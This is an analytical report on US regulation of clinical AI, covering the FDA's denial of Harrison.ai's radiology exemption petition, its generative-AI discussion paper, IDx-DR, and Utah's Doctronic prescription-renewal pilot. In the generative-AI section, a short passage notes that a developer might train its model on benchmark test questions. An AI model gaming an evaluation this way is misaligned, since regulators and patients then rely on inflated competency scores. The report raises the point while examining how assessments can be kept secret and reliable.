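| Detection and diagnosis | Finds suspicious areas and assesses them | One for detection, diagnosis or both |
| Triage | Alerts the radiologist to urgent scans | One for triage |

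A company could have used its earlier clearance to sell quite different products. The combined category includes software for both fractures and cancer, so a company with one clearance for finding broken bones could have started selling software that assesses mammograms. It would still have had to carry out the tests required by the special controls, but the FDA would not have checked the results before sale.

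In exchange, Harrison.ai offered safeguards for use in clinics, which the American College of Radiology (2026), a professional association, describes in its comment to the FDA. Makers would write a plan for monitoring each product's performance, let clinics export its results, and put the instructions for use inside the software. They would sell only to sites with a training program for the product, and its main users would have to be able to interpret the images without it.

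Harrison.ai's main argument was that American patients get narrower tools than patients abroad. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the company's claim that manufacturers often cut down their products for the US market and seek clearance for only a few well-defined tasks. Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* describes software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings, as a radiologist would. The company's nine FDA clearances cover 13 uses in chest X-rays and brain scans. The company also says AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and that the country could be short up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

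The gap between what companies sell in the United States and elsewhere seems real, and it could hurt patients. If nobody reads a chest X-ray until the next morning, software that flags a collapsed lung at night could save a life. But Harrison.ai, which would profit from easier access, has shown mainly that broader tools are available elsewhere, not that patients there do better because of them. FDA review is also only one possible reason for low use in the United States. Another is that practices get no dedicated payment for checking and monitoring AI, as the American College of Radiology points out.

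Checking for many findings can also create problems that tests of single findings don't reveal. Suppose a tool checks for 100 findings and has a specificity of 99% for each. If its errors are independent, a healthy patient has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one false flag. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same patients, which would lower that figure, but the maker would have to test the whole tool to find out by how much.

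### Objections from radiologists and patient advocates

The FDA received 48 comments, by Harrison.ai's count, and most opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA 2026) argued that success with one product does not guarantee success with the next. A mammogram and a brain scan use different physics, show different diseases and contain different distortions. The society also warned that AI can fail silently, by missing a finding or delaying a diagnosis, and that monitoring after sale is too underdeveloped to replace review before sale.

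The American College of Radiology did not reject an exemption outright, but its members thought companies could abuse this one, for example by seeking clearance for a simple product only to unlock the exemption for a harder one. The college suggested requiring experience with the same type of device, similar AI and a related kind of image. Experience with software for flat chest X-rays, for example, should not count toward software for three-dimensional chest scans.

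The college's members also worried that while large hospitals might be able to test an exempt product themselves, most practices, especially small ones, would have to trust the manufacturer. Practices would also have less basic information about these products. The college bases its public catalog of AI products on the FDA's clearance summaries, and an exempt product would have no summary unless the FDA required a substitute.

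The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) considers the petition from the patient's perspective. The center, a nonprofit think tank, cites a large study in which older detection software for digital mammograms did not improve sensitivity, specificity or the cancer detection rate. Some radiologists found a smaller share of cancers when they used it. Clinics had already adopted such software widely by the time researchers had good evidence about it.

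That is a good reason to monitor products after sale, but a weaker defense of pre-market review. Detection software for mammograms once needed full pre-market approval, the strictest route, and clinics still bought products that turned out to help little.

### Why the FDA refused

The FDA denied Harrison.ai's petition on April 1, 2026, less than three weeks before the deadline to respond. By law, a petition of this kind is granted automatically if the agency does not respond within 180 days. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* summarizes and quotes the 16-page denial letter.

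The FDA rejected the idea that one clearance demonstrates general competence. A clearance applies to one device and does not certify the company's methods, which may be different next time. A manufacturer might not even have experience with the processes behind its own cleared device. The letter gives no example, but a company could have bought the product from another developer.

The agency supported this with its own records. It looked at every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code for this kind of software (a product code labels a narrow group of similar devices). It had put all of these submissions on hold, pausing review until the company addressed its questions. In each case, the reasons included shortcomings in the company's performance testing or in the results. Many of the companies already had authorization for similar software.

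Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that if even experienced companies never get through without a hold, the FDA's expectations may be the problem. The record fits both explanations. A hold could mean that a company had to fix software that missed too many cancers, or that it had to reanalyze good results in the format a reviewer preferred. To settle the matter, the FDA would have to publish how often companies changed the product or narrowed its use after a hold, and how often they only supplied more paperwork. Even so, the record undermines the petition's central assumption, since these companies clearly did not learn from an earlier authorization what the FDA would require the next time.

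The FDA also objected to treating detection and diagnosis as interchangeable. To test detection software, a company has to know where all the tumors are and count how many the software marks. Diagnosis software starts from an area that the radiologist has already selected, so the company has to test whether the software's score separates cancers from harmless lumps. A company can be good at the first kind of test without ever having done the second. The two tests can also differ in their patients, their images and their method for establishing the right answer.

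The promised monitoring did not persuade the agency either. Under the petition, each manufacturer would have assessed its own product's risk and decided whether its monitoring plan was adequate. The FDA would have had no way to evaluate these plans before the products were sold. A company that underestimated the danger of its software would probably also have monitored it too lightly.

In the part of the letter with the widest implications, the FDA disagreed with Harrison.ai's argument that changes affecting safety are "readily detected by users, licensed radiologists, through visual examination of the images". When a radiologist reads a scan, nobody may yet know whether the patient has the disease, and the software's output can lead to a wrong diagnosis before anyone finds out. In screening mammography, for example, a radiologist often can't be certain whether an area marked by the software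 is cancer without a biopsy.

In effect, the FDA rejected clinician oversight as a substitute for pre-market review, at least for this software. The petition had offered unusually strong oversight by limiting use to people who could read the images unaided. The FDA answered that even a qualified reader often lacks the information needed to recognize an error. This agrees with the experiments above, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

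The same reasoning makes the FDA's policy on decision support look inconsistent. In January 2026, three months before the denial, the agency stopped requiring review for some software that calculates a patient's risk of disease, partly because a clinician can review the basis for the score. But a doctor can't tell from one patient's record that a score is half of what it should be, just as a radiologist can't tell from one image whether a mark is cancer. The FDA has a legal reason to treat the two kinds of software differently, since software that analyzes images can never be non-device CDS, but that doesn't show that doctors are better at spotting errors in risk scores than in image analysis.

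The denial surprised some observers because the administration generally favors deregulation and the petition had cited the administration's plans to promote AI. Mintz's *FDA in Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, notes that the petition's reasoning could have applied to every class II device. According to *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the agency argued that the exemption would not be in the public interest and that the law did not allow it.

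### How far the case for leaving review alone goes

The FDA's letter supports keeping a check before sale. Its reviewers found shortcomings in experienced companies' tests before any patient had been exposed to the product. Clearance also produces a public summary that buyers can read, even if it is incomplete. Manufacturers can already use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for updates, as the FDA suggested to Harrison.ai.

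But few of those who defended review against the petition wanted to leave it as it is. RSNA wants to strengthen PCCPs and make them mandatory, have hospitals as well as makers report problems directly to the FDA, and require makers to publish a history of every change to their software. It also wants Congress to consider giving the agency clearer powers over monitoring. The National Center for Health Research wants evidence that software improves patients' health, which a 510(k) does not normally require. The FDA only had to decide whether to remove review for certain products, so its letter is not an argument that the current tests are good enough.

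Harrison.ai still thinks the FDA requires the wrong tests. After the denial, it endorsed several suggestions from the public comments, including that the FDA accept tests of the software alone in place of reader studies. The company's reason is that clinicians routinely verify AI's recommendations. But a reader study is the main pre-market test of whether they do, so if the FDA dropped it for that reason, it would be assuming the result.

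The American College of Radiology takes a position surprisingly close to Harrison.ai's, suggesting that reader studies may matter less if the FDA limits exempt products to users who can interpret the images themselves. This reasoning depends on expertise protecting people from bad advice, and the experiments with wrong suggestions show that it often doesn't.

Other suggestions are more convincing. Harrison.ai wants the FDA to make more use of data from other countries, where some products have already read millions of scans. Such data could reveal rare failures that a test on 3,000 images would miss, although the FDA would need to check that the patients and machines resemble American ones. The company also wants the FDA to track how often manufacturers remove features from a product during review. The FDA counts withdrawn and rejected applications, but not products that reach the market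 with fewer features than planned.

That count would help correct a bias in the debate. If cleared software misses a tumor, someone may notice and report it, but nobody files a report when a tumor goes unnoticed because a useful product is still under review or was never submitted. Nobody knows how much harm patients suffer this way, so neither side can show that the present level of review is about right.

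### Testing software like a doctor

The case for leaving review alone is weakest for generative AI. A maker of mammography software can test it on a few thousand mammograms because it will only ever receive mammograms. A chatbot can get any question in any wording and may answer the same question differently the next day.

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests assessing such a product's competency through a process loosely modeled on how medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the assessment's two parts. In benchmarking, the maker tests the product outside patient care on its medical knowledge, reasoning, safety, communication and handling of unfamiliar cases. If the software can carry out a multi-step task by itself, the maker also tests whether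 it plans and completes the steps safely. Clinical confirmation then checks whether the product works on real patients' information.

Suppose a company wants to sell a chatbot that advises adults with chest pain. For benchmarking, it might write several thousand test conversations and score whether the chatbot asks about the important symptoms and sends the right people to an emergency department. For clinical confirmation, it could start with old messages from real patients, then try "shadow deployment", in which the chatbot runs in a working clinic but nobody acts on its answers. Doctors could judge those answers, or the company could compare them with each patient's eventual diagnosis. If the risk were high enough, the FDA might want a prospective study, in which patients use the chatbot and researchers follow what happens to them. The agency says such a study may not be necessary for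 every product.

Exams are a less reliable guide to software than to people. Someone who can interpret a difficult heart recording almost certainly knows that crushing chest pain is urgent, so examiners don't need to test everything. A language model's abilities can be more uneven. GPT-4, for example, followed Weissman and colleagues' rules on preventive care but broke them in emergencies, so a benchmark of mostly routine questions would have given it an excellent score.

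A developer might also train its model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. The FDA asks whether independent organizations could maintain the test sets or carry out parts of the assessment, which would make it easier to keep the questions secret. Shadow deployment avoids this problem because the patients are new, but it can't show how people respond to the advice, such as whether a patient who is told to go to hospital decides to wait until morning.

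The company supplying a chatbot's underlying model may also update it after the product passes review. Covington reports that the FDA would still expect the device maker to evaluate the finished product, and that the agency asks how contracts or technical controls could help makers detect and respond to such updates. The agency also suggests that developers of general models could voluntarily give it confidential information, which device makers could cite in their own submissions. This would save each maker from obtaining the same details, but it would not show that a particular chatbot still gave safe advice after an update.

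### Less certainty before sale in return for monitoring

No test can cover everything a chatbot might encounter, so the FDA asks whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the product closely afterward. Monitoring might include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for a decline in performance.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off the agency would be making. If a product gives a dangerous answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent test cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p shows that, after n cases without a dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The table applies this, using invented numbers, to a product that 50,000 patients use in its first month.

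| Test cases without a dangerous answer | Highest plausible rate | Dangerous answers possible in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

If the FDA accepted the smaller test, clinicians would have to find the remaining problems by monitoring. Suppose the true rate of dangerous answers is 1% and clinicians review a random 500 of the month's 50,000 conversations. They would find about five dangerous answers, which should be enough to raise the alarm. Monitoring can limit how long a fault lasts, but by the end of that month about 500 patients would already have received a dangerous answer.

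The trade could still be worthwhile. If the chatbot also persuades many people with heart attacks to call an ambulance when they would otherwise have stayed at home, a longer test delays that benefit. The trade is easiest to justify when a mistake does little harm and is soon noticed, and when someone has the authority to switch the product off. It is much harder to justify when errors stay hidden for years, as missed cancers can.

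Four months earlier, the FDA had rejected a petition from Harrison.ai that proposed a similar exchange. The petition would have let manufacturers judge their own monitoring plans and sell products that the FDA had never examined. The discussion paper's approach would keep FDA review of each product, and the agency could refuse authorization if the monitoring plan was poor. But the agency's criticism of the petition also applies to this approach, because clinicians who review a sample of answers can only count the errors they recognize.

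Responses to the paper so far reflect who would have to do the extra work. Hospitals and doctors' groups want developers to be accountable for their products' performance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants regulators to consider the presence of a qualified human reviewer when they rate a product's risk, which is hard to reconcile with the FDA's doubts about what radiologists can detect. In its earlier comment on the petition, the National Center for Health Research warned against reducing review before monitoring systems exist. It also mentioned the FDA's long-standing staff shortages, which would make it harder for the agency to act on what monitoring found.

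Lawyers have concentrated on what the paper leaves undecided. Lenz counts 26 questions in it. The paper sets no policy and, the FDA states, does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. If the agency does need them, Congress would have to act first. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years after that. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, authorizing the first PCCPs as early as 2020, before Congress had written them into law. Companies with generative AI products may again learn the rules from the first product the FDA authorizes.

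The comment period ended on October 19, 2026. In November the agency was still planning to develop a policy on generative AI. Its December contract with ECRI to monitor AI devices in hospitals is a step toward the monitoring that the trade would require, but it does not change what a company must show before selling a device.

### Paying for software the FDA has authorized

The Health Tech Investment Act, a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced in April 2025, would leave pre-market review alone and change who pays for the software. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, often makes no separate payment when a hospital uses AI to analyze an outpatient's scan. Under the bill, Medicare would pay for such services through a temporary category for new technology for at least five years while it collected data on their costs.

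To qualify for payment, a service would have to use a device that the FDA has cleared or approved. This would give companies a reason to seek FDA review instead of designing products to avoid it. A product that skipped clearance under an exemption like the one Harrison.ai wanted might therefore not have qualified. The American College of Radiology raised a similar concern about the billing codes doctors use today, because the criteria for permanent codes refer to FDA clearance where a product requires it.

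Under the bill, Medicare could also pay for years for software that was cleared as equivalent to an older product, even if nobody has ever shown that it helps patients. Hospitals would have more reason to buy the software, but the bill would not require them to spend any of the money on checking how well it works on their own patients.

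## Software that acts without a clinician's prior approval

In 2018 the FDA authorized LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, as an autonomous test for diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes can cause. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing a chatbot that renews prescriptions under a state waiver instead of an FDA authorization.

### An autonomous eye test

At a primary care clinic, a staff member photographs both of a patient's eyes, and IDx-DR reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should be tested again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result.

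The FDA based its De Novo decision on a prospective trial, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took retinal photographs after a short training course. Certified photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading center graded those images to establish the correct diagnosis.

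Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. Adjusted for the recruitment of extra high-risk patients, the sensitivity was 87.2% and the specificity 90.7%, above the company's preset targets of 85% and 82.5%.

This test was more demanding than Lunit's, which used stored mammograms, because it included problems that occur in a clinic, such as inexperienced photographers. The software still missed about one in eight of the patients it was meant to find. Some of them would be caught a year later if they came back.

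The FDA also limited the test to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the clinic has to use a particular camera. People with blurred vision, floaters or past eye surgery should see a specialist directly, as should pregnant women, whose retinopathy can worsen quickly. The software checks only for retinopathy, so a negative result doesn't rule out other eye diseases such as glaucoma.

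Later evidence suggests that the main benefit is getting more patients tested. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either the AI test during a diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of those the software flagged, 64% then went to an eye doctor. The participants were below the FDA's minimum age for the test, and the trial measured attendance, not eyesight. Still, referral to a specialist is a poor safeguard when nearly four in five patients don't go.

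Autonomous software can therefore pass the FDA's existing review, at least when its task is narrow. IDx-DR receives one kind of image and gives one of two answers, and the company could establish the right answer independently. Prescription renewal is harder to test because the software has to interview the patient, and two competent doctors may disagree about what to do.

### How Utah's renewal pilot works

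A 2024 Utah law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to waive rules temporarily so that companies can test AI products. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed not to treat Doctronic's renewals as unlicensed practice. The state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026.

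Doctronic may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician prescribed the drug before. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient creates an account, and an outside identity service confirms who they are. This also stops people from collecting extra refills under several accounts.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
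3. Doctronic queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
4. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The software either approves the renewal, which goes to the patient's pharmacy, or escalates the case to a physician.

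Patients can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries. Many are routine, such as cetirizine for allergies, but the list also includes antidepressants, birth control pills, diabetes drugs and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The list excludes controlled substances, such as opioids. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also excludes injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

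Physician review loosens as the pilot proceeds:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ from this. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug category and 10% of cases after that. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes the second phase as a 10% sample. A 10% sample in phase 2 would leave most patients without any physician review much earlier. The AI office's director can amend the plan in writing, but in April 2026 the state still described phase 2 as requiring clinician review soon after each prescription.

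According to Fierce Healthcare, Phase 1 was still in force about seven months after the launch, so a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The agreement runs for 12 months from signing, so Doctronic would need an extension to continue past October 2026. The state can grant only one extension, of up to a year.

Under the waiver, the licensing division also will not discipline a physician for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorized, even if the physician has not dealt with the patient. In phase 3, most prescriptions could carry the name of a doctor who never saw the case. The label identifying the AI is therefore important, because a pharmacist or patient who read only the doctor's name might assume more clinician oversight than there was.

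### The early results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for example when the patient needed new laboratory work. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, so readers can't calculate how precise the percentages are.

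The state reported two figures for the recommended renewals, 91% and 97%, which measure different things. The first reviewing physician agreed with the software in 91% of cases and wanted more information in the other 9%, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then looked at those disputed cases. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate. For an invented total of 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out as follows:

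| Software's decision | Physicians' judgment | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Renew | Neither found renewal appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure favors the software because a second opinion could only raise it. There is no report of a second physician reviewing the 655 agreed cases, and one might have objected to some of them.

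The state attributes the disputed cases to ordinary disagreement between reviewers. That explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. If the first physicians' doubts had been random, second physicians would have shared them about 9% of the time, but they did so in about a third of the disputed cases (22 of 65 in the table). Some of the renewals evidently had a problem that two doctors could see, unless knowing about the first physician's objection influenced the second.

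Physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the case would look simple to the reviewer as well. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they may have been subject to automation bias if they saw the software's recommendation before deciding. In a better test, physicians would interview a random sample of the same patients themselves, without seeing the software's decision.

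Utah has started an independent evaluation. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, reports that physician reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging if the physicians reviewed the same cases independently, but much less so if the comparison relies on second opinions about disputed cases.

Unnecessary escalations can also harm patients, for example if someone runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a doctor. Reviewers thought 31% of the escalations were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, but this would probably also let through some cases that a physician should see. The state's AI office says it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

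### What a clean safety record can show

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its software and its physicians as at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside security testers found potential weaknesses to deliberate misuse of the chatbot, but the state considers harm to ordinary users unlikely.

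The absence of serious events is weak evidence of safety when there are few patients. If none of the 250 patients planned for phase 1 had a serious event, the upper limit on the rate of such events would still be about 3/250, or 1.2%, by the same calculation as for the chatbot tests above.

Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. Among 20,000 patients, a rate of 1.2% would mean 240 serious events. If the 1,000 patients in phase 2 also had no serious events, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%, or 48 events. Both rates are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower.

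The calculation assumes that someone would notice every event. But a patient whose kidneys slowly deteriorate on an unsuitable drug may not connect this with a renewal months earlier, and Doctronic has to report only harm it knows about. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, but many patients return for second and third prescriptions, so 250 renewals would be weaker evidence than one renewal each for 250 patients.

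The phase 1 safety record reflects the software and a physician working together. If a doctor stops a dangerous renewal, the record shows no injury. The physicians' objections are therefore a better guide to phase 3 than the absence of injuries. At the published rates, 20,000 requests would produce 14,400 recommended renewals, including about 430 that neither physician would have approved without more information. A monthly review of 5% to 10% would find roughly 22 to 43 of these, after the drugs had been dispensed. Most of the 430 might be harmless, but phase 1 can't establish that because the physicians intervened.

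Doctronic also had evidence from before the pilot, a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits that it cited in its proposal to the state. Its AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Company founders co-wrote the study, and treating patients at an urgent-care visit is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three months.

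### The medical board's call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and check for side effects and new drug interactions. Without this review, it said, patients could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

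The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals, but reprimanded its members for writing the letter outside a public meeting.

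The reply addresses the board's concern about phase 1 but not about phase 3, in which physicians would no longer check most renewals. The state later made a partial concession on the board's complaint about consultation. The director of the AI office told Fierce Healthcare that the office had set up a joint working group with the board.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, focused on the later phases in a June 25 letter. It argued that agreement with physicians does not by itself show that software is safe to use independently. It said researchers should also examine whether the software misses significant problems, wrongly refuses renewals, or works less well for some groups of patients. The college wants the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence supports them, but it doesn't say how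 large a study would be enough.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed suspension and warned that physicians under pressure to work quickly may approve the AI's recommendations without properly checking them. This concern applies even to phase 1. The group asks medical boards to require records of when clinicians override the AI. In the Utah pilot, physicians held back 9% of recommended renewals, which suggests that they were not approving them automatically. A falling rate in later months would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that the software had improved or that the doctors had stopped looking closely.

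Doctors have a professional interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, and Doctronic has a commercial interest in taking it over. Knowing about these interests is not enough to determine how carefully the average refill is reviewed today.

### Access and missing records

Doctronic's founders say that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and about 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. A new patient can wait weeks or months for an appointment. A prescription renewal through Doctronic usually takes less than 30 minutes, its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fortune.

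The AI office cites an estimate that not taking prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Most of those deaths have little to do with renewals, since people also stop taking drugs because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, which he says includes cost. The pilot could address only part of that share, and the state says it has no robust evidence of any benefit yet.

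A stronger argument is that a chatbot may well be more careful than a busy clinic if it asks about side effects and the clinic doesn't. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memorandum points out that covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little review of recent test results. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. Researchers could test the argument by randomly assigning patients to Doctronic or their usual clinic and comparing gaps in treatment, hospital visits and medication errors.

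The same memorandum concedes that the main weakness of the comparison is that Doctronic has access to the list of drugs a patient received, but not necessarily to the full medical record. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Missing information matters most in long-term treatment because kidney function, for example, can change without the patient noticing.

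The office considered requiring access to patients' records but decided against it because many of the people the pilot is meant to help have no regular doctor. It proposed that Doctronic recommend sharing the record or having a free video visit, and ask patients why if they decline both. It argued that the list of eligible drugs already leaves out those for which a full record matters most.

That argument is hard to reconcile with the list. The memorandum gives kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins and thyroid tests as examples of useful information in a patient's record. The list includes metformin, several statins, the thyroid drug levothyroxine and lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that usually calls for checks of kidney function and potassium. The office may be right that the remaining risk is small, but it has not excluded every drug that needs monitoring.

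It did propose tighter rules for some of the riskier drugs, after members of the medical and pharmacy boards objected:

- Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms and can also cause them, would come off the list.
- Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding and planned procedures before each refill. Any worrying answer would go to a physician. They would also need current laboratory results and a physician visit at about 90 days.
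- The software could not renew short courses of steroids.
- Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

According to state slides, one drug, presumably flecainide, has come off the list. The episode is a reason to consult the boards before a launch, because their members spotted a hazard that remained after earlier reviews by the company and the state.

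The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The agreement with the state preserves patients' right to sue, but a patient who read those terms might not have tried to. The office wanted Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

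### Whether the FDA has jurisdiction

Utah can suspend its own licensing rules, but it can't waive federal law. The agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law and responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs, but does not settle whether the company needs one from the FDA.

The case that the software is a device is fairly strong. US device law covers products meant to treat disease, and software that decides whether a patient stays on a heart drug seems to fit. The exclusion for decision support covers recommendations to a professional who can review them, so it is unlikely to apply in phase 3, when most renewals would go ahead without a professional. Public Citizen cites several legal scholars who think autonomous prescribing systems are probably devices.

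States regulate the practice of medicine by licensing doctors, and the FDA does not approve a physician's judgment. A state could argue that deciding on a renewal is the practice of medicine, so software that takes over this part of a physician's job should not need FDA approval either. But this would let a company avoid device law by making its product more autonomous. UpDoc needed FDA clearance for software that adjusts insulin within limits a clinician sets, so it would be odd if Doctronic needed none because its software makes more of the decision itself.

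The software's legal status could also change between phases. In phase 1, it prepares a recommendation that a physician approves, which looks more like decision support, even though it also interviews the patient. In phase 3, the same code authorizes the drug. Under the FDA's approach to intended use, that difference could matter more than any change to the algorithm.

The question has little practical effect for now because the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This signal is not a ruling that the software falls outside the FDA's authority, and future FDA leaders could take a different view. Meanwhile, no federal reviewer has to approve Doctronic's tests before Utah moves to the next phase.

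The stakes are growing as Utah adds more pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on. Legion renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Nolla is moving into first prescriptions for acne, which requires the software to diagnose the patient, not only decide whether to continue an existing treatment. The state has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals.

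Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warned of this kind of expansion in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk, but she worries that once officials have accepted a product, its maker may extend it without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs and, eventually, new prescriptions such as antibiotics. Data on renewals would provide little evidence about whether it can do either safely.

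### Proposals to let AI prescribe

In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025. The bill would count AI as a practitioner who can prescribe a drug under federal law if a state authorizes the AI to prescribe that drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorized the technology.

The bill would be stricter than Utah's pilot in one respect, though it sounds more radical, because Doctronic would have to meet an FDA condition and could not rely on a state waiver alone. It is less clear how much protection that condition would add, since a 510(k) clearance, which is based on equivalence to an older device, would satisfy it. The bill sets no standard of evidence for prescribing and does not require a physician to review any of the prescriptions, though a state could add such requirements when it authorized the software.

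H.R. 238 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It had not become law by July 2026, when the Associated Press reported that federal law still did not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Proposals in Idaho and Iowa would instead have the state license the AI. A license could clarify who is responsible for the software under state law, but it would not replace FDA authorization if the software is a device. It might not satisfy federal prescription law either. That law requires a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug, and courts could decide that only a person can be such a practitioner. H.R. 238 would remove that doubt, but only for products the FDA had also authorized.

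Licensing has some advantages over Utah's method of negotiating with one company at a time, because a state could publish one set of standards for every applicant and suspend the license of a product that fails to meet them. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania quoted by TechTarget, argues that medicine needs to develop common standards for deciding when AI is ready to practice, much as it did for doctors. Utah is considering a form of licensing too, and its slides outline a possible system in which the FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle misconduct afterward.

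Software differs from doctors in ways that complicate licensing. A doctor who misunderstands a drug harms their own patients, while a fault in licensed software can affect every patient who uses it on the same day. Unlike a doctor, software can also change overnight after passing the exam, so a state would have to decide whether a license covers the company, the product or one particular version, and which updates require a new test.
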